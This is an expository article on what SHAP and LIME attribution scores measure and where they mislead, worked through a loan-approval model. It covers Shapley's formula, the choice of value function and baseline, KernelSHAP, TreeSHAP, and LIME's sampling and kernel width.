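# The Limits of SHAP and LIME as Explanations of Black-Box Models

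## Black-box models and the questions an explanation can answer

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining individual predictions of a trained machine learning model. Both change the inputs, measure how the output changes, and give each input a score, called an *attribution*. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) compared ten explanation tools by their number of stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and SHAP and LIME were the most popular. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 70.6% reported using this general kind of attribution.

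### The loan model

A machine learning model is a function. It takes a list of inputs, called *features*, and returns an output, and training is the process that fits the function to past examples. Imagine a lender whose model takes three features and returns an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay:

f(income, debt, postcode) = estimated probability of repayment

The lender approves anyone who scores 0.50 or more. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £10,000 and lives in the Northside district. The model returns 0.40 and the lender refuses the loan. If the same applicant had earned £45,000, the model would have returned 0.55.

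If the model were small, the lender's staff could read it. A decision tree, for example, is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions (is income above £40,000? is debt below £5,000?), and a person can follow an application through it. Combining the answers of hundreds of trees in a tree *ensemble* often improves predictions, but the ensemble is too large to read even though each tree is still readable. With 1,000 trees of ten questions each, a single output depends on 10,000 answers. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, and it may contain millions of learned weights, few of which correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.

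These are the usual examples of a *black-box model*. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. A secret model may be simple. Much of the appeal of SHAP and LIME is that they can be used on either kind, because they need only a model's inputs and outputs.

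Rudin advises building a readable model instead of explaining a black box. She reports that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on data like the lender's, which has a few meaningful columns. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors as input, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes matches its accuracy. Her advice is less useful where nobody knows how to build a readable model of comparable ability. Moshkovitz and colleagues put large language models in that category, and they think after-the-fact methods are often the only tools available for such models.

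A *post hoc* explanation is produced by a separate method after training, without changing the model. It is *local* if it concerns one prediction and *global* if it concerns the model as a whole. Local and global explanations can differ without either being wrong. For example, postcode might matter a great deal across all the lender's applicants but not at all for someone so rich that every tree votes to approve. LIME is a local method, but it was introduced with a procedure that selects a small, varied set of local explanations to represent the whole model. SHAP scores are also local, and users commonly average their absolute values over many predictions to rank features globally.

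### Where the two methods came from

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the people who earned it. The players join one at a time, and each receives the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order. For example, two people each hold a right-hand glove, a third holds a left-hand glove, and only a complete pair is worth anything, say £6. The owner of the left glove completes a pair on joining in four of the six possible orders, and so receives £4. The other two receive £1 each.

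LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed the method, which imitates the black box near one input with a *surrogate model*, a model simple enough to read, and uses the surrogate's weights as the scores. It is "model-agnostic" because it makes no assumptions about what is inside the black box. Unlike SHAP, it is not based on game theory.

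A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) connected these two lines of work. Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations in the same form, a starting value plus one score per feature. They showed that among explanations of this form, only Shapley's averages have three properties they considered desirable. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), treats the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee acknowledged that other researchers had already used Shapley's averages to explain predictions. The paper's own contributions were the common framework and faster ways to estimate the scores.

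### Four things "why?" can mean

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that the word "why" is ambiguous. When the refused applicant asks why, they could want to know at least four things: which changes to the application would have altered the score, how the model computed the score of 0.40, what makes borrowers repay or default in real life, and what in the lender's old records led the model to score people this way.

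Researchers do not always say which of these questions they want an explanation to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences, and found that only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. This figure is approximate, since the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample. When the purpose is not stated, users make their own guesses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) attributes some misreadings to explanations that do not mean what people would intuitively expect, and proposes that providers state up front what users can and cannot conclude from an explanation.

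Finding out which changes would alter the output is the easiest of the four, because it only requires changing the inputs, running the model again and comparing the results. The incomes in the loan example come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which suggests telling applicants that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan at £45,000. The paper distinguishes such statements from accounts of an algorithm's internal logic. It also stresses that the statements require no knowledge of how the world works. For example, if somebody trusts a person for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty.

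Even so, the size of the change matters. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define several grades of irrelevance for a feature. It is globally irrelevant if two inputs that differ only in that feature always receive the same output. It is locally irrelevant if this holds in some neighbourhood of one particular input, and pointwise irrelevant if the slope of the output with respect to the feature is zero at that input. For smooth models, global irrelevance implies local and local implies pointwise, but neither implication holds in reverse. The difference between global and local irrelevance is easy to see in tree models because their output changes in steps. Raising income from £30,000 to £31,000 might leave the applicant at 0.40 while raising it to £45,000 brings approval, so anyone who tried only small changes would conclude that income was irrelevant.

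In their general-purpose forms, SHAP and LIME collect this kind of evidence and combine it over many altered inputs. Lundberg and Lee also describe faster versions of SHAP for particular types of model. These versions use the model's weights, but they still return approximately the same scores rather than a record of the model's computation.

A model's outputs alone are not enough to establish how it computes them. Suppose one lender's program divides debt by income and applies a rule to the ratio, while another's looks up the answer in a table that covers every possible application, and the two always agree. Comparing their outputs could not reveal that they work differently. Someone would have to read the programs, or alter their parts and see what happens. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*,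 call the second approach *component attribution*. Researchers disturb a neuron, a layer or a larger subnetwork and measure the effect on the output, much as SHAP and LIME disturb the inputs.

Rudin gives an example of the damage done by confusing a model's outputs with its computation. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That rule would misdescribe how the original model reached its predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations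 with age and criminal history. In her view, many so-called explanations are "summaries of predictions" and should be called that.

Third, the applicant might be asking whether living in Northside makes people less likely to repay, which is a question about borrowers rather than the model. Answering it requires changing where people live and seeing whether repayment changes, finding a natural event that did something similar, or defending causal assumptions under which the existing records can stand in for the experiment. Raskutti and colleagues accordingly define a feature as causally irrelevant if intervening to set it to any value leaves the distribution of real outcomes unchanged. A model can use a causally irrelevant feature or leave out a causally relevant one. The lender's model may use postcode even though moving house would not make anyone more likely to repay. It may also leave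 out debt, which does cause defaults, because debt and income moved together so closely in the old records that using both would not have improved its predictions.

A statement about a program can easily become a statement about people, as when a writer shortens "higher income raises the predicted probability of repayment" to "higher income raises the probability of repayment". *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents this change of wording in applied business research, where it typically happens without comment. Lundberg and Lee encouraged it somewhat by listing an understanding of the process being modelled among the benefits of interpreting a model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, states by contrast that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these become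 causal only under assumptions that users rarely state and data rarely satisfy. The distinction also matters to people who only want to know whether the model is sound. An attribution can reveal that the model uses postcode, but whether postcode is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts repayment in the old records for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, depends on facts about Northside. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that detecting spurious features requires causal knowledge that current attribution methods cannot supply.

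That leaves the training data. Perhaps a single badly run branch in Northside failed to collect on its loans for two years, and its records caused the model to mark down the whole district. The direct test is to remove those records, retrain the model and see how the applicant's score changes. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard version, *leave-one-out*, which removes one training example at a time and retrains after each removal. This takes a lot of computation, and much of the research on *data attribution* consists of approximations that need less. SHAP and LIME analyze the finished model without retraining it, so a high SHAP or LIME score for postcode can give the lender a reason to check the Northside records, but it doesn't show which records were responsible.

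### Faithfulness, robustness and stability

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that LIME can "explain the predictions of any classifier or regressor in a faithful way" (a classifier predicts a category, a regressor a number). *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model it describes. If the lender's model refused the applicant because of postcode but the explanation cites income, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when it is shown to a judge.

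Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for less. They conceded that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they settled for *local* faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation match how the model's outputs behave near the input in question. They also acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

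"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on models simple enough that the words they used could be checked directly. The researchers trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME can identify which words a simple model uses. The experiment doesn't show how well LIME does on models that can't be checked this way, and it didn't test whether the explanations capture how a model combines the words.

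Researchers disagree about how much unfaithfulness is tolerable. Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere could replace it, and that users cannot trust an explanation in any particular case if it is wrong a tenth of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that every approximation loses something, but they conclude that, because a critic can always find a counterexample, it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Their proposal seems more workable, though it helps the refused applicant only if someone can measure how faithful the explanation is for that one prediction.

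*Robustness* is the degree to which a model's output stays the same under small or irrelevant changes to the input. If a clerk types £30,100 instead of £30,000, the model is robust to that mistake if the score goes from 0.40 to 0.41, but not if it jumps to 0.60.

*Stability* is the corresponding property of the explanation, the degree to which it stays the same when someone reruns the method, slightly changes the input or retrains the model. LIME changes the input at random, so one run could rank income first and another run on the same application could rank postcode first, even though the model returns 0.40 both times. Stability across models is harder to judge. Salih and colleagues trained four types of model to identify which of 1,500 people in the UK Biobank health database had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index last of ten features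 in two of them and third in another. The four models are different functions, so all of these rankings could be correct.

Raskutti and colleagues point out that a conclusion about a feature can be perfectly stable and still concern the wrong notion of importance. For example, a method that ranks postcode first on every run does not help a lender who wants to know whether moving house makes people repay.

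## What a SHAP score measures

A SHAP score is one feature's share of the gap between the model's prediction for one input and its average prediction over some set of data. Shapley's rule divides that gap among the features once every combination of features has a value. Game theory does not determine those values, and researchers disagree about how to choose them.

### Shapley's formula

Write n for the number of features and S for any set of them. A *value function*, v, gives each set a number v(S), which stands for what the model's output is worth when only the features in S are known. The score of feature i is

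φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second pair of brackets holds the amount that feature i adds on joining S. In the first pair, |S| is the number of features in S and the exclamation marks are factorials (4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). That fraction is the probability that, if the features join in random order, exactly the members of S have joined before i. With three features, income joins first in a third of the orders and last in another third. It joins after debt alone in a sixth of them, and after postcode alone in the remaining sixth.

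For example, a model might have two yes/no features and return 10 if both are yes and 0 otherwise. In the data, each feature is yes half the time, independently of the other. For someone with two yeses, the expected output is 2.5 before either feature is known, because a quarter of people get 10. It rises to 5 once one feature is known and to 10 once both are. A feature therefore adds 2.5 if it is revealed first and 5 if it is revealed second, and its SHAP score is the average, 3.75. The two scores sum to 7.5, the difference between this person's prediction of 10 and the average output of 2.5.

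*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes the same calculation in another way. Each feature contributes 2.5 on its own, and the pair contributes another 2.5 that neither could contribute alone. This extra amount is an *interaction*. Shapley's rule splits every interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature here scores 2.5 plus 1.25, or 3.75. The score doesn't show how much of it came from the interaction.

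Shapley's rule has four properties:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the whole gap between v(all features) and v(no features).
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- *Null player* (or *dummy*): a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- *Additivity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

No other rule has all four properties. For example, a rule that always lets the first feature join first would give the two features above scores of 2.5 and 5. That rule is efficient and additive and gives null players nothing, but it violates symmetry.

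Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on a shorter list of requirements and claimed that symmetry follows from them. They required versions of efficiency and the null player property, as well as *consistency*, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its score must not fall. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that the claim is false, because a fixed-order rule meets all three requirements without being symmetric. SHAP's scores are still symmetric because it averages over all the orders, but symmetry has to be assumed for SHAP to be the only rule that meets the requirements.

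All of these properties concern v rather than the model. A feature that the model never reads can still change v(S), in which case the null player property does not require its score to be zero.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

It is harder to work out what a lender's model would return without the applicant's debt than what two people in the glove game could earn without the third, because most models cannot run with an input missing. One older approach, which Lundberg and Lee describe, trains a separate model on every set of features. With 20 features that means more than a million models, and the scores describe all of them rather than the one that refused the loan. SHAP keeps the original model and averages its output over values that the missing features might have taken.

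The *observational* value function averages the model's output over cases that share the known values. If only the applicant's income of £30,000 is known, it averages over people who earn £30,000. The *interventional* value function sets everybody's income to £30,000, keeps their debt and postcode, and averages the outputs. If people on low incomes usually have small debts, the interventional average includes combinations of a low income and a large debt that the observational average mostly leaves out.

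The difference is clearest when one feature duplicates another. Suppose the model returns x₁, the data also contain an exact copy, x₂, and both have a mean of zero.

| Known features | Interventional value | Observational value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ only | 0 | x₁ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |
| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and 0 | x₁/2 and x₁/2 |

Knowing x₂ is enough to work out x₁, so the observational value function gives x₂ half the credit even though the model does not use it. The interventional value function gives x₂ nothing, because changing x₂ never changes the output.

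Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational value function. Because observational averages are hard to compute, they estimated them by assuming that the features were independent. The two value functions are equal when features are independent, but features in real data are usually correlated. In that case, their general-purpose method produces interventional scores instead of the observational scores in SHAP's definition.

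### Which value function is right

Sundararajan and Najmi criticise the observational definition. They show that computing it directly from the training data amounts to filtering a table. Each time a feature becomes known, the calculation drops the rows that do not match the person in question on that feature. If the features are continuous, there may be no other row that matches the person exactly on even one of them. The first feature to become known then accounts for the whole gap, and every feature ends up with the same score no matter what the model does. Counting near matches as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

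They also fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the other seven, including age and sex, also had nonzero observational scores. An auditor who relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that the model uses a patient's sex.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. Moving out of Northside might change a borrower's income, but typing a different postcode into the form doesn't change the income entered there. When the question is about the program, the entered values are the causes of the output, and each can be changed without changing the others. The interventional value function simulates such changes, so it requires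 no knowledge of how postcode and income affect each other in real life. In their view, Lundberg and Lee had the definition wrong but the approximation right, so researchers who tried to "improve" SHAP by estimating the observational averages more accurately were making it worse.

Interventional scores have a different problem, which is that they depend partly on inputs that cannot occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. The lender might similarly add the ratio of debt to income as a feature. The refused applicant's ratio is one third, but the interventional method will combine this person's income and debt with other people's ratios, creating arithmetically impossible applications. The training data contained no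 such cases, and the model's outputs for them don't matter to anyone, yet they enter the average. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others in which a model discriminates against real people but not in the artificial cases, so that its SHAP scores look fair.

They call the choice between the value functions a "catch-22" because the observational version has another problem besides the ones Sundararajan and Najmi found. Its scores depend on which features the analyst lists. In the model that outputs 10 for two yeses, adding a third column that copies the second feature changes the observational scores from 3.75 and 3.75 to about 4.17 for the first feature and 1.67 for each of the duplicates. The model's predictions for actual people don't change, but the first feature now appears to matter more, and the second and its copy together get only 3.33. If one of the duplicates were a sensitive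 characteristic, two auditors could reach different figures for the same model just by including different columns.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argues that each value function suits a different purpose. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses. Observational scores are "true to the data" because they reflect the correlations among features. The researchers trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in a health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero. When they included it in the observational calculation, it received credit, and the other features' scores shrank.

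They then ran an experiment for each purpose. The first used a model of loan defaults trained on data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by SHAP score and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This is a weak test because their model was linear on the scale they measured, and on that scale an interventional score is the change from setting a feature to its average. The experiment confirms that the formula works as intended, but applicants still could not act on a score for a feature like age.

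The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and an invented drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers fitted a Lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational scores spread the credit across each group and so recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores. But interventional scores did about as well when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a related regression that spreads its weights across correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the observational scores took six hours.

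The name "true to the data" also overstates what an observational score measures. The score still describes the model's outputs, even if the model is bad, and it will credit a gene that has no effect as long as that gene is correlated with one the model uses. The experiment shows that spreading credit among correlated genes can help scientists decide which genes to test next, but not that the scores identify causes.

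*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to Chen and colleagues' preference. It argues that being true to the model removes the model from the setting in which people use it, and that this is unhelpful for judging the model's effects on real populations. Suppose a lender's model leaves out race but uses postcodes that are closely correlated with it. An interventional score of zero for race would be correct about the program but could mislead someone who wanted to know whether the lender treats racial groups differently. An observational score might alert them to the problem, but comparing refusal rates across groups would too, and is simpler. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

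*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the interventional and observational versions "a source of controversy". The interventional version seems better for someone asking how a program responds to its inputs, because the observational one can credit an input the program never reads. That person should still check whether the calculation relies heavily on impossible cases.

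Some researchers would rather add causal knowledge to the calculation. Kumar and colleagues describe *asymmetric Shapley values*, which Frye and others proposed. This method deliberately gives up symmetry and counts only some of the orders in which features could join, such as those that put causes before their effects. If x₂ in the earlier example is a copy because x₁ causes it, then x₁ always joins first and gets all the credit, even with the observational value function. Kumar and colleagues think the method's sensitivity to the analyst's prior knowledge of the causes is a significant limitation.

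In 2020, Heskes and others proposed *causal Shapley values*, which are based on intervening on the person rather than on the form, so changing income can also change debt if income affects debt in real life. This again requires knowing how the world works, a requirement Janzing and colleagues had avoided. *cc-Shapley* (2026) continues work in this direction and claims in its subtitle that measuring feature importance "Needs Causal Context".

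### The baseline

Whichever value function the lender picks, the scores also depend on the *baseline*, the data or reference point against which the prediction is compared. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues give the interventional score as

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the weight of the feature, xᵢ is its value for this person and μᵢ is its average in the baseline data. Suppose the lender's model is linear and adds 0.01 to the predicted probability of repayment for every £1,000 of income. If applicants earn £40,000 on average, the refused applicant's income of £30,000 scores −0.10. Compared with approved applicants, who earn an average of £50,000, it scores −0.20. Compared with other refused applicants, who earn an average of £28,000, it scores +0.02. Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, but income has gone from counting against the applicant to counting in their favour.

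Sundararajan and Najmi consider this freedom useful. Their method, *Baseline Shapley*, replaces each missing feature with its value in a single reference case. They suggest that a refused applicant might want a reference case that shares every characteristic the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only changeable features receive scores. They admit that users must then choose the reference case and understand how it affects the result. When no single case stands out, they suggest averaging the scores over many.

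"Draw the missing features from the data" is ambiguous when several are missing. An analyst can take them all from one randomly chosen person, which preserves the correlations among them, or take each from a different person. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model multiplies two features that are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Its average output is 0.5 if both values come from the same person but 0.25 if they come from different people. The scores add up to the model's output minus this average, so for someone with two 1s they total 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

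Sometimes these choices make no difference. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the interventional and observational values are equal when the features are independent. They also prove that, for a linear model, the interventional values are the same as those from a single reference case with average features. But applicants' incomes, debts and postcodes are unlikely to be independent, and a tree ensemble is not a linear model.

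### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, *KernelSHAP*, needs only the model's outputs and a sample of background data. It works as follows:

1. Choose many different sets of features.
2. For each set, take the background rows and overwrite the chosen features with the applicant's values. Run the model on all of the altered rows and average the outputs to estimate v(S).
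3. Fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. Give each set the weight (n − 1) / (C × |S| × (n − |S|)), where C is the number of sets of the same size.
4. Report the regression coefficients as the scores.

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a set containing one feature 70 times the weight of a set containing five. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the regression has to match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly. In the model that returns 10 for two yeses, the coefficients must add up to 7.5. Each feature on its own adds 2.5, so the coefficients are the two numbers that sum to 7.5 and lie as close as possible to 2.5. Each is 3.75, the same as Shapley's formula gives. LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but Lundberg and Lee showed that its usual weights do not produce Shapley's scores.

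For n features, the exact calculation takes time proportional to 2ⁿ + n³. Ten features produce 1,024 sets, but 30 produce more than a billion, so in practice the algorithm samples them. Explaining one prediction with 2,000 sets and 100 background rows requires running the model 200,000 times. Lundberg and Lee tested the sampling on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer runs of the model than an earlier method that sampled the orders of features directly.

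*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) approximates the scores with a regression that can include interactions among up to k features, instead of a purely additive one. Like KernelSHAP, it assumes that the features are independent. A better approximation of this kind brings the estimate closer to the interventional score, but it does not settle whether that is the right score.

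*TreeSHAP* avoids sampling by using the structure of a tree ensemble. To find v(S) in a single tree, it starts at the top and follows the applicant's answer at each question about a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it goes down both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each. Repeating this for every set would take time proportional to T × L × M × 2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and M the number of features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a way to handle all the sets in one pass by tracking what proportion of them reaches each leaf. The time is then proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees.

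For a model with 30 features and 1,000 trees, each of depth ten with 1,024 leaves, that reduces roughly 30 million billion steps to about 100 million. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces D² to D, which would cut the number of steps here by another factor of about ten. It doesn't improve accuracy, since TreeSHAP's answers were already exact.

However, they are exact only for the value function that the tree defines. Sundararajan and Najmi found the original description unclear and asked Lundberg by email what the method assumed about the features. He replied that it uses "the distribution generated by the tree". The resulting value function can differ from both of those above. Suppose the two yes/no features now agree 90% of the time, each is still yes for half of the people, and a tree splits on feature 1 and then, if feature 1 is yes, on feature 2.

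| Known to be yes | Interventional value | Observational value | TreeSHAP's original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Feature 1 only | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Feature 2 only | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Scores for features 1 and 2 | 2.75 and 2.75 | 2.75 and 2.75 | 4.75 and 0.75 |

The two features are interchangeable in both the model's predictions and the data. TreeSHAP's original method still gives feature 1 more than six times the score of feature 2, only because the tree splits on feature 1 first. A tree with the same splits in the opposite order would make identical predictions but reverse the scores.

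TreeSHAP now also has an interventional mode, which uses a reference dataset instead of the branch shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the two modes give different attributions whenever features are correlated. A report of TreeSHAP scores is therefore incomplete unless it names the mode used.

A related problem affects *Deep SHAP*, Lundberg and Lee's fast version for neural networks, which calculates scores for small parts of the network and passes them backwards to the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a network that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, against a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies the first two features together and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives the first two a quarter each and the third a half. If it starts with the last two, the first feature gets a half and the others a quarter each. Applying Shapley's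 rule to the whole function gives each feature a third in both cases.

### How to read a score

Suppose the lender's linear model returns 0.60 on average and 0.40 for the refused applicant, and income has an interventional score of −0.10. The lender can then say that income accounts for half of the 0.20 shortfall, compared with all applicants in the baseline data. The lender must specify the baseline and the value function for this claim to have a definite meaning. The units must also be right, because analysts often explain a classifier's log odds, and scores that add up to a difference in log odds do not add up to the difference in probability.

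Salih and colleagues advise users to focus on the order of the features rather than their scores. That might prevent some misreadings, but it discards the efficiency guarantee that the scores sum to the gap. A ranking of income, debt and postcode is the same whether income accounts for nearly all of the gap or barely more than debt does.

In a linear model, setting income to its average would change the output by exactly the amount of the interventional score, with the sign reversed, but this does not hold in general. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for a "sickness score" that is 2 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, 5 if the patient has only one of them and 0 if the patient has neither. Starting from a patient with neither symptom, each symptom adds 5 if it is added first and subtracts 3 if it is added second, so when a patient has both, each has a SHAP score of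 +1, the average of the two. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME. The +1 is a reasonable way to share credit but a bad prediction of what treatment would do, because curing the cough of a patient who has both symptoms would *raise* the sickness score from 2 to 5.

Two models can also have the same SHAP scores but respond differently to the same change. Suppose one model returns 10 when two independent yes-or-no features are both yes, and 0 otherwise. Another returns 10 for two yeses, 2.5 for one and −5 for none. Both models' outputs average 2.5, and when both answers are yes, SHAP gives each feature 3.75 in either model. Changing one answer to no lowers the first model's output to 0 and the second's to 2.5. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result of this kind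 for decision trees.

A feature can have a SHAP score of zero even when it affects the model's output. In the linear formula, an applicant with exactly average debt gets a debt score of zero however large the coefficient on debt is, and borrowing another £10,000 could still get the application rejected.

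## What a LIME explanation measures

A LIME score is a coefficient in a small linear model fitted to the black box's outputs on altered copies of one input. The score depends on the black box, and also on how the analyst alters the copies and how much weight each copy gets in the fit.

### The algorithm

The method of Ribeiro and colleagues works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a list of *interpretable features*, each of which can be on or off. In a film review, one feature might be the presence of the word "dull".
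2. Make several thousand altered copies by switching off random sets of features.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which features are on, using at most K features.
6. Report its coefficients as the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate model g that minimises

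Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy, z′ is the copy's list of ones and zeros, and π(z) is its weight. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it zero for a surrogate with up to K features and infinite for anything larger. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so LIME first picks K features with a Lasso and then fits their coefficients by least squares. A feature that misses the cut gets no score, even if the black box uses it.

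The weight of a copy is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the *kernel width*. A copy at a distance of σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree ensemble using 5,000 copies. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

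### What "off" means

In text, switching off a word deletes it. In an image, the features are *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and switching one off turns it grey. The black box may work with different quantities, such as lists of numbers that represent words. Using words and patches makes the explanation easier to read but limits what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which a list of patches cannot explain because no patch is responsible for the label.

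An applicant's income has no natural "off" state, so LIME's public software defines one using bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the software's default procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. It divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a copy of the applicant, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. Income is "on" if the copy's income falls in the same bin as the applicant's, and "off" otherwise. Because the software picks the bins independently, it pairs low incomes with large debts even if almost no such applicants exist, much as KernelSHAP does.

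The weight then depends only on m, the number of features that have moved to another bin. It is exp(−m/(2ν²)), where ν is again a kernel width, and Garreau and von Luxburg give its default as √(0.75d) for d features. With three features, copies that differ in none, one, two or all three have weights of 1, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51. Because the default width grows with the number of features, a copy that differs in every feature always counts about half as much as one that differs in none, so the weighting is only loosely "local".

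### "Local" is a setting

Take a black box with a single input that returns its cube, f(z) = z³, and explain the output at z = 0. Suppose the altered copies come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and LIME uses their values directly, without bins, and weights them equally. The slope of the best-fitting line is

E[z × z³] / E[z²] = 3s⁴ / s² = 3s²

The slope is 0.03 when s is 0.1, 3 when s is 1 and 12 when s is 2. The true derivative at z = 0 is 0. All four numbers are correct. A slope of 3 is the best linear summary of the cube over inputs mostly between −2 and 2, and 0.03 is the best summary over inputs mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. A reader who does not know s therefore learns little from "z has a score of 3".

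Changing the kernel width has the same effect as changing s. If the copies have a standard deviation of 1 and weights of exp(−z²/(2w²)), the regression behaves as if they came from a normal distribution with variance w²/(1 + w²). The slope is 1.5 with a width of 1 and falls back to about 0.03 with a width of 0.1.

The width can also distort explanations of even linear models. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to when the black box is linear. Each coefficient is proportional to the black box's weight for that feature, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. Features that the black box does not use get coefficients of approximately zero. They tested the formula on a model with ten inputs that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although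 the two inputs have equal and opposite weights. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ disappeared but the one for x₁ did not.

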